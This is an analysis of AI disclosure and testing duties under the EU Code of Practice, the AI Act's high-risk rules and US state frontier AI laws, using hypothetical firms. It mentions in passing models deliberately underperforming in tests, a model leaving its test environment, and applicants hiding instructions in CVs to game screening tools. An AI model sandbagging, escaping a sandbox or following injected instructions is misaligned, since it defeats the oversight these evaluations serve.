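Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time they place the model on the market (Measure 7.7). They can't redact it unless national security law requires them to. They don't have to wait for approval, so the AI Office may well be reading the report while people are already using the model.

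A signatory can also submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead with the release and describing any wider changes in risk. The interim report doesn't have to contain the test results required by Measure 7.3, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

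Signatories must update the report when they have grounds to believe that their justification has been seriously weakened, for example by an incident or a new way of testing (Measure 7.6). If they deliberately change a model in a way that requires an update, they must complete it before releasing the changed version. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months and include a log of what changed. They can skip this six-month update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so the report on a successor will often reach the AI Office before the older model's six-month update does.

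### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is as accurate as possible in the test setting. It is externally valid if the result is a good guide to what the model does elsewhere. It is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.

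Samwald and colleagues' examples address many of the problems that make system cards hard to compare. To demonstrate internal validity, a signatory could use large enough samples, measure statistical significance, keep test questions out of the training data, or report how often human graders agree. Because these are only examples, one signatory might rely on large samples and another on a close reading of transcripts, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

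A signatory to the Code can show that its results are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and methods. The AI Office could then repeat tests that outsiders can't. A developer could therefore comply fully with the Code and still face the complaint Simula made about Anthropic, that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of its results.

The requirements for elicitation are stricter. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers they are worried about, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms in tests, and it will be hard to show that they have done so for GPT-6 Astra.

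Signatories must also involve qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators need enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are not a required minimum and OpenAI used several other testers.

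### What the public gets

Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It doesn't specify who decides when publication is necessary, so presumably the signatory decides first and the AI Office can object.

On a narrow reading, publication will seldom be necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report. On a broader reading, outside researchers need to see at least the main results, because they can spot errors that the developer and an overstretched regulator miss. I think the broader reading is better, though a company that took the narrow one would not be obviously wrong. The chapter's recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk, and they encourage cooperation with researchers and civil society.

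A published summary of a Model Report needs only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure requires no scores, sample sizes or test names, and sets no deadline. Signatories can also remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Protecting safeguards is a sensible reason, because a detailed account of a filter can help people get around it. Removals for commercial reasons are harder to police, because readers can't tell whether a missing score was commercially sensitive or merely embarrassing. The AI Office can, however, compare the summary with the full report.

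No summary is necessary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, a model must raise no materially different risk scenarios than a reference model and score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known reason to think it riskier. Anthropic argued in a similar way that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, but still published a full card.

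The reference model is normally one that has been through the whole risk assessment and has a Model Report. But a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can also be used if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A signatory could therefore avoid public reporting on a new model by comparing it with an old one that never had a Model Report. This shouldn't apply to the most advanced models, which score higher than any model from mid-2025, but it could cover smaller and cheaper ones.

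OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra goes far beyond what Measure 10.2 requires, so the measure won't get more disclosure from developers that already publish the most. It might have more effect on a signatory such as Mistral, which earned no points for risk disclosure in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, if Mistral has a model with systemic risk.

The Code contains another route to public results, which may be more useful. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't normally delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. An evaluator with access to models from several developers could run one test on all of them and publish the scores side by side. But each signatory selects the evaluators, and the Code doesn't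 define an adequate number.

### One evaluation, two readers

Suppose Alder signs the Code and tests whether its new model can exploit software flaws. The table shows what Alder would send to the AI Office and what it might publish if it did the minimum.

| | AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 33 of 60 tasks solved (55%) | "Below our threshold for serious cyber risk" |
| Alder's threshold | 60% | Not given |
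| Scoring | Up to ten attempts at each task; one success is enough | Not given |
| Human baseline | Security professionals solve 24 of 60 (40%) | Not given |
| Previous model | 15 of 60 (25%) | "Improved on our previous model" |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, with internet access and coding tools | "Tested under demanding conditions" |
| Samples | Five random transcripts, plus one in which the model left the test environment | None |
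| Outside test | Full report from an evaluator | "External experts also tested the model" |
| Safeguards | Design, test results and known weaknesses | "We monitor for misuse" |

Every statement in the public column is true, but the AI Office, unlike readers of the public summary, can see that the model beats the professionals, has more than doubled its predecessor's score and is three tasks short of the threshold. With 60 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 67%, so the model's true success rate on tasks like these could be above the threshold. Since the Code requires a safety margin, the AI Office would have good reason to ask whether five percentage points are enough.

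Alder could publish the whole left-hand column, apart from details that would help attackers or that belong to the outside evaluator. The Code lets a signatory provide its report through a public link, so one document could serve both audiences. Alder could also publish nothing, arguing that publication wasn't necessary. It couldn't easily use the exemption for similarly safe models, because its new model is much better at hacking than the old one.

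### What the Code leaves open

The Code requires all signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI must do more on manipulation under the Code than under its own Preparedness Framework. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights or public health, but they have more discretion over which to include. Much of what a typical system card covers, such as the accuracy of medical answers, may therefore never appear in a Model Report.

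The Code doesn't prescribe a common test for any of the four risks. It doesn't set a pass mark either, since each signatory defines its own risk tiers. The final estimates can also take different forms. Alder could call a risk "moderate" while Birch gave a probability and a range of damage in euros, and both would satisfy Measure 3.4. METR offers a template with sample risk tiers, which developers could copy, but notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's wording.

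In March 2025, alongside the third draft, the drafters announced that the final Code would have no key performance indicators (measurable signs of whether a signatory is keeping a commitment). The final chapter's recitals give several reasons for flexibility: the best ways to evaluate these models are still changing, effort should be in proportion to risk, and developers should be free to find better or more efficient methods. The first reason is good, because a test fixed in 2025 might now be useless.

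That argument is stronger against a fixed test than against indicators in general. The AI Office could, for instance, have counted the share of evaluations with a confidence interval, or the days that outside testers had with the model, and these measures would still work after the tests changed. Article 56 also requires the AI Office to aim for codes that include key performance indicators "as appropriate", so lawmakers evidently thought they could be useful. Without indicators, the AI Office has to enforce words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and a developer can reasonably disagree with it about what they require.

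Common tests could still emerge without anyone prescribing them. The chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best, and it often requires signatories to go beyond that to the state of the art. If most developers adopted one good test for cyberattacks, the others would find it harder to justify a weaker one. The AI Office can ask signatories to explain their choice of method, and because it reads all the reports, it is in a good position to see which tests work. But the companies under scrutiny would have a large say in the standard.

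### Who signed, and what the others must do

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among other companies, had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and complained that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter went too far. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not listed as signatories either.

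xAI signed only in part, but it accepted the chapter that contains the Model Report. Of the five developers whose safety documents were compared earlier, only Meta has not committed to that chapter.

Providers that refuse to sign the Code still have all their duties under the Act. Articles 53 and 55 require providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. xAI has to do this for the duties in the chapters it rejected, and Meta has to do it for the duties in every chapter. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, whereas a harmonised standard, once published, would give providers that follow it a legal presumption of conformity.

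Neither article specifies what an alternative should look like. Meta could send the AI Office a document much like a Model Report or organise its evidence differently, as long as the result satisfies the Commission. It does not have to include five random samples, send an update every six months or publish a summary. Meta still publishes a long safety report on Muse Spark, while a signatory with a similarly safe model may publish nothing. Whether a company has signed is therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

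## What does the AI Act require for high-risk systems?

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their systems are, but it lets them choose the metric and sets no minimum score. The public will be able to read the declared figures for most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring. The test records behind those figures go to regulators.

### Declared figures and the evidence behind them

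According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness is the ability to cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity includes protection against tampering with the training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the Commission's *Recital 74* page. For example, a 5% error rate might be acceptable in a tool that marks school essays but not in one that looks for tumours.

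The provider must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use, which are written for "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists other required contents, including the robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. The wording mentions metrics only for accuracy, so a provider might be able to describe robustness in words. The instructions must cover the system's performance for specific groups of people and information about the test data only "when appropriate".

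Article 11 also requires a much more detailed technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the file must include the provider's test procedures, the main characteristics of its test data, its metrics, and signed and dated test reports. It must also cover potentially discriminatory impacts and the system's accuracy for specific groups. The provider must explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system and will have to defend that choice to an authority that asks, whereas a chatbot developer can use an odd metric in a system card without explanation.

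The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to let small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly larger than that, submit a simplified technical file. Those that do must use a form designed by the Commission, so their files may look more alike than those of large companies. But the amendments also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027, to give providers more flexibility.

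### Who can read the figures

| Document | Figures in it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Test reports, metrics and the reasons for choosing them | National authorities, and outside assessors for some systems |
| Instructions for use | Declared accuracy, with expected robustness and cybersecurity | Organisations that use the system, and the public for most listed uses |
| EU database entry | No separate accuracy field, but it includes the instructions for use | The public, for most listed uses |

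The EU database makes the declared figures public. Article 49 requires providers to register most systems with a use listed in Annex III before putting them on the market, and Article 71 makes most entries public. Annex VIII requires an entry to include the system's electronic instructions for use, which state its declared accuracy, though the entry has no separate field for accuracy. A rejected job applicant could therefore look up the accuracy that a screening tool's provider had declared.

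The public database has large exceptions. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only authorities can see, and their entries omit the instructions for use. Providers register systems for critical infrastructure at national level. The registration duty doesn't cover medical devices and other regulated products unless they also have a listed use.

The amendments left these rules unchanged but shortened the entry for a system that has a listed use and that its provider considers too harmless to count as high-risk. The provider no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons, but it must still write down its assessment and show it to national authorities on request.

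Few people will read the technical file. The European Parliament and Council explain that, of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessment, so the provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance. An authority can ask for the file later, and national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce discrimination law, can obtain it through that authority when they need it for their work.

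A small firm with a CV-screening tool will have to publish an accuracy figure, but the developer of a far more powerful model may not have to publish any test results.

### Two tools for screening CVs

A firm that sells a CV-screening tool has to make choices about at least four kinds of figure:

| Subject | Example of a choice | In the technical file | In the instructions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
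| Accuracy | Count all errors, or only qualified applicants rejected | Metric, test reports and reasons for the choice | Metric and level |
| Differences between groups | Which groups to compare, and on which error | Accuracy for each group and possible discrimination | Performance by group, when appropriate |
| Robustness | Change the layout of a CV, or remove some of its dates | Metric and test reports | Expected level |
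| Cybersecurity | Which attacks to try, and how many times | Protective measures and test reports | Expected level |

The problems with attack success rates also apply to the last row, for example when a provider tests whether applicants can raise their ranking by hiding instructions in their CVs.

Suppose two firms, Cedar and Elm, test their tools on the same 1,000 past applications, half from men and half from women. Recruiters have judged 100 of the men and 100 of the women to be qualified.

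| Result | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men rejected | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Qualified women rejected | 30 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 40 of 800 | 108 of 800 |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 85% |
| Gap between women and men in qualified applicants rejected | 20 points | 2 points |

Cedar chooses overall accuracy as its main metric, arguing that employers want as few mistakes as possible. Elm chooses the share of qualified applicants rejected (21%) and adds the gap between women and men, arguing that wrongly rejecting people is the most serious harm. Both arguments are reasonable, and Article 15 doesn't rule out either metric. But an employer who sees "92% accurate" beside "rejects 21% of qualified applicants" will probably prefer Cedar, without learning that Cedar rejects 20% of qualified applicants and that three quarters of those rejected are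 women.

Overall accuracy is also easy to misread. A tool that rejected all 1,000 applicants would be 80% accurate, because 800 of them are unqualified.

Cedar could make even its gap look small by reporting shortlisting rates instead of wrongful rejections. If the 40 unqualified applicants on its shortlist are half men and half women, it shortlists 22% of all men and 18% of all women. That is a gap of four points, compared with 20 points for wrongful rejections, and both figures are accurate. The 20-point gap might still get Cedar into trouble under discrimination law or the Act's rules on biased data, but Article 15 sets no maximum.

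Even if providers used the same metric, their figures could still mislead. With only 100 qualified applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for Elm's gap runs from about −9 to 13 points, so the true gap may be much larger than the measured one. Articles 13 and 15 don't explicitly require providers to declare such intervals. The figures also depend on who decided which applicants were qualified. If past recruiters undervalued women, a tool could score well by repeating their mistakes.

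To compare error rates between ethnic groups, for example, a provider needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law specially protects. The amended Act allows a provider to use such sensitive data to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deletion protects privacy but may prevent an authority from repeating the test later.

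Spain's AI supervisory agency also leaves the choice of metric to the provider. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) advises providers to choose metrics that suit the system's purpose and to document their values and thresholds. The guide's chapter on technical documentation includes a model card, so the format that Mitchell and colleagues designed for the public may also be used in files that mostly regulators will read.

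### Could technical standards narrow the choice?

Harmonised standards could narrow the choice of metrics considerably, but the one on accuracy is running late. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy and robustness, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing them. The presumption of conformity will apply once the EU has listed the standards in its Official Journal.

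By July 2026, the committee had published 18 documents and was working on another 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The published documents included a standard on quality management, the internal procedures that a provider uses to comply with the Act. Standards on bias, data quality and transparency were still in development. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to members for formal comment in May, as did a draft on cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already taken what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the work.

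Work on the accuracy standard has formally restarted. Accuracy and robustness used to share a draft, and Serbia's standards institute, ISS, closed its comment period on that draft in January 2026. The committee has since split the two subjects into separate projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for both, two days after the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. The new projects will presumably reuse much of the old draft, so they may move faster than the start date suggests.

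The published descriptions suggest a procedure for choosing metrics rather than a fixed list. DIN says the old draft offered "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular uses. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the new accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector". A standard that covers exam marking, credit scoring and CV screening could hardly prescribe one metric for all of them. It could still require every provider to report confidence intervals or error rates for each group, but the descriptions leave that open.

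More specialised standards could go further. According to Portail Qualité, JTC 21 is developing evaluation methods for computer vision and a standard on measuring and managing bias, and international committees are working on performance measurement for systems that classify or recommend. If one of these standards fixed the formula for the gap in error rates, Cedar could no longer use a different formula from Elm and present its four points as comparable to Elm's two. The firms might still compare different groups or accept different gaps. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the firms could also decline to use the standard, but they would then have to describe their own solution in detail in the technical file.

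Two firms that used the same formula on different applications would get figures that aren't comparable. They would need a shared benchmark. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes, which specialise in accurate measurement. It doesn't require the Commission to produce a benchmark or make providers use one. Recital 74 cites EU law on weighing and measuring instruments as a precedent, but that law goes much further by setting maximum permissible errors for the instruments it covers.

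A benchmark for CV screening would also be hard to run. If the Commission published the test CVs, providers could train their tools on them. If it kept them secret, somebody would have to run the tests and decide which applicants were qualified, for jobs in different countries and professions. A shared test is still worth developing, because without one the public database will contain many accuracy figures that nobody can compare.

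### The delay

The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on the late standards and on delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for assessing compliance. They also thought that keeping the original dates would raise providers' costs more than was justified. Providers now have until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, an extension of 16 months, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products, an extension of 12 months.

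The new dates are fixed, so if the accuracy standard is late again, providers will have to choose and justify their metrics without it. The Commission could then adopt common specifications, its own technical rules, which also give a presumption of compliance.

The postponement covers the requirements for high-risk systems, the duties of providers and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It doesn't cover the duty to register, which is in a different section of the Act. But until the classification rules apply, providers probably have nothing to register.

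The database will also start out incomplete, because most systems already on the market are exempt. Cedar could start selling its tool to private employers before 2 December 2027 and keep selling the same version afterwards without declaring any figures. This gives firms a reason to release products early and then avoid major changes, although avoiding them is hard when the underlying models improve every few months.

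For regulated products, the accuracy rules may differ by sector. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, including those in Articles 13 and 15. Machinery now falls almost entirely under its own legislation, and the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to it. This spares manufacturers duplicate work but makes a single format for all high-risk systems less likely.

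### Why a chatbot's system card isn't enough

A firm that builds a CV-screening tool on a chatbot's model can't meet its duties by pointing to the model's system card. Suppose Cedar's tool runs on GPT-6 Astra. How often it rejects qualified women depends partly on the model, but also on Cedar's instructions to it, how the tool extracts text from CVs, and the score below which it rejects an applicant. OpenAI's card can't cover any of Cedar's choices, and its main sections have no test for bias between demographic groups. Researchers, including Mamirov and colleagues, have scored model cards against Annex IV, but even a card with a perfect score wouldn't include the accuracy of a particular hiring tool.

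Cedar can find most of its figures by testing the finished tool. It mainly needs OpenAI to provide information that it can't get by testing, such as known weaknesses, relevant details of the training data, and warning of any changes to the model. Cedar also has to explain in its technical file how it used and adapted another company's pre-trained system. The minimum information that model providers must give firms like Cedar doesn't include evaluation results, so Cedar may have to negotiate for them.

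Article 25 requires a high-risk provider and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how the requirement will work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

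An employer that turns a ready-made chatbot into a screening tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that Cedar has. The chatbot's original provider must give the employer adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to specify this.

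Under another of the 2026 amendments, if OpenAI sold its own CV-screening tool, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. The Office could then check the tool's declared accuracy against what it knew about the model. A national authority would normally supervise Cedar's tool, and that authority may never have seen OpenAI's Model Report.

Consistent model performance may be the hardest thing for Cedar to secure. If OpenAI updates the model, the 92% that Cedar declared may no longer be true, even though Cedar has changed nothing. The Act requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, so Cedar's agreement with OpenAI should guarantee either a fixed version of the model or enough notice to repeat the tests and correct the figure.

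## Do laws outside the EU require the same disclosures?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety results whenever they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptional amount of computing power. The EU requires publication only under certain conditions, which often won't be met. But the state laws require only summaries, and state officials receive nothing comparable to the detailed Model Report that developers send to the EU's AI Office.

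### What California requires

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law replaced a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

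*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish two documents. One is a framework that describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and decides whether to release a model. The other is a transparency report, due by the release of a new or substantially modified model. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under the framework. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less need to publish only basic facts about a frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

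A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains far more. But the law doesn't define "summary", so a much less detailed report could comply. Alder could probably reuse its minimal EU summary, which put its model below the threshold for serious cyber risk but left out the 55% score and the 60% threshold. Alder would also have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but not necessarily what they found.

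Unlike a signatory to the EU Code, Alder couldn't skip the report by arguing that publication was unnecessary or that its model was as safe as an older one. It also couldn't claim that the model was far below the threshold, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This duty to explain is better than the EU's rule for public summaries, under which readers may not know that anything is missing. But developers can easily avoid it, because it applies only to redactions and not to scores they never included in the summary.

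California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office doesn't automatically receive a fuller version of the transparency report, so state officials may know no more about a model's test results than anyone who reads its system card.

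The law also fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This makes their promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague ones. If Alder promised not to release any model with an attack success rate above 5% and then released one at 6%, the Attorney General could easily prove a violation. A violation would be much harder to prove if a rival had promised only to "take test results into account". The EU Code limits this problem by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

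### What New York and Illinois add

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk, required contents for transparency reports and grounds for redaction. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but lawmakers dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

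New York's most useful addition may be an office in its Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could, for example, propose that developers publish the number of attempts, the grader and the sample size beside every safety score. It is not required to do so, but its power to consider new requirements is probably the clearest way for any of the three laws to make public reports more comparable.

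Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act doesn't specify fields or units. If Alder and Birch both published a data file with an entry for "attack success rate", a computer could compare Alder's 4% with Birch's 20%, even though the tests allow different numbers of attempts. Machine-readable reports would help researchers only if they also described the test procedure.

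From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts these audits with the developer-written disclosures that California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act require.

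The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting, not whether the model is safe. For Alder, this could mean checking that it ran the tests it promised and applied its 5% limit. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether 5% was a sensible limit, or rerun Alder's test on Birch's model. Audits could still make methods more alike if a few firms audited most developers and came to expect the same records from each.

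Auditors can read unredacted documents, but the developer can impose security restrictions. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The state also gets the redacted copy, so a private auditor may see evidence that officials don't.

It isn't entirely clear when developers must start publishing transparency reports under the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives the same date for transparency reports. The law takes effect a year earlier and sets no separate date for those reports. The risk summaries in them must describe assessments under the framework, so they seem more likely to be due from 2028, but the basic facts about a model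 may be due from 2027. The difference matters little in practice because California already requires both the summaries and the basic facts.

### The EU Code beside the state laws

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California |
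| Which risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and any others the signatory identifies | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control, above a fixed level of harm | As California | As California |
| What goes to the public | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary | Framework, and a report with risk summaries at each release | As California | As California, with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report |
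| What goes to the authorities | Full Model Report and serious incidents | Internal-use summaries and critical incidents | As California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| Permitted redactions | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, also safeguard details and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other legal requirements, with an explanation | As California | As California |
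| Prescribed safety metric | None | None | None | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers deploy their frontier models nationwide. That fairly describes the duty to report, but not the test results developers report. The legislatures of California and New York both declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" information was necessary, but their laws let each developer choose its own tests.

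The EU's law covers smaller training runs than the three state laws do. A company that used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its best model would normally have the EU's extra duties for systemic risk, but none of the duties in the state laws. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, but it still has to comply with California's law, which requires it to publish a report on each model that exceeds the computing threshold, as its best ones presumably do.

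The two approaches also serve different readers. If every developer complied fully, the AI Office would have enough detail to notice that Alder and Birch had counted successes differently. Under California's law, a journalist or a rival's safety researcher would be sure of getting a report, but it might not contain enough detail to compare the two models. Outside researchers would ideally have a report as detailed as the EU's and as public as California's, but neither law requires one.

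### Different definitions of risk

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

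The EU Code has no matching figure, and the words "single incident" exclude some large harms from the state definition. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent commits 60 unrelated frauds that cost the victims $20 million each. The losses total $1.2 billion, but each fraud is far below the threshold. A signatory to the Code couldn't dismiss the risk for that reason alone.

Cybersecurity reports could differ too, because the state definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the Code's cyber category also covers models that help human attackers. Many of the developers' tests measure that kind of help. If a criminal used a model to write malware and then directed the attack himself, the attack might fall outside the state definition. Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess, isn't on the states' list.

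The same test results could therefore support different statements. A developer might tell the AI Office that its model gives human hackers substantial help, and tell Californians that it found no catastrophic cyber risk. Both statements could be true, but the public would get the more reassuring one. To avoid misleading anyone, the developer could state the definition of catastrophic risk beside its conclusion.

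The state laws are broader in one respect, because they require developers to regularly send the authorities summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which could include models they never release. A Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market.

### How one document could satisfy both

A developer could write one report for the EU and all three states, with a full version for the AI Office and a redacted one for everyone else. The state laws accept a system card that contains the required information, and the Code lets signatories provide a Model Report through a public link.

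Alder would start with the Model Report because it needs the most detail. It would then add the basic facts that the states require, including a way for people to contact the company, and a section that applies the states' definition of catastrophic risk to its results. That section might conclude that the model could help a skilled hacker but couldn't cause $1 billion in damage without supervision.

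For the public version, Alder would remove only what the state laws allow, and explain each removal. It should be careful about using the EU's broader exception for "sensitive commercial information", because a score that could hurt sales isn't necessarily a trade secret. Illinois would also require the risk summaries in a machine-readable file. The public version would normally be detailed enough to also serve as the EU's summary.

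Alder would have to publish the public version by the release date. The Code sometimes lets a signatory submit the full Model Report late, but the states require their report before or at release. Alder would also have to keep the EU version up to date, while the states require a new report only for a new or substantially modified model.

Sending the report to the AI Office wouldn't by itself satisfy any of the states. California and New York let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's rules on incident reporting. Illinois allows this for its whole law if the federal rule also requires outside audits. None of the three allows developers to substitute foreign rules in the same way.

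If several developers combined their reports in this way, the reports would probably share headings and cover the same risks, but their scores could still come from different tests.

### Federal attempts to override the states

No federal statute had overridden the state laws by the end of November 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a team to challenge such laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI rules counted as "onerous". The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither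 the president nor the Commission can cancel state laws.

States can still change their laws under pressure. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated high-risk uses such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

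The most important federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill grew out of their June discussion draft, which would have required developers to disclose which risks they assessed, the results and the steps they took in response, much as California does. The draft would also have required developers to hire auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill would require both model cards and audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

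As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a different plan that would make the federal law a minimum and keep more protective state laws in force. She hadn't released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

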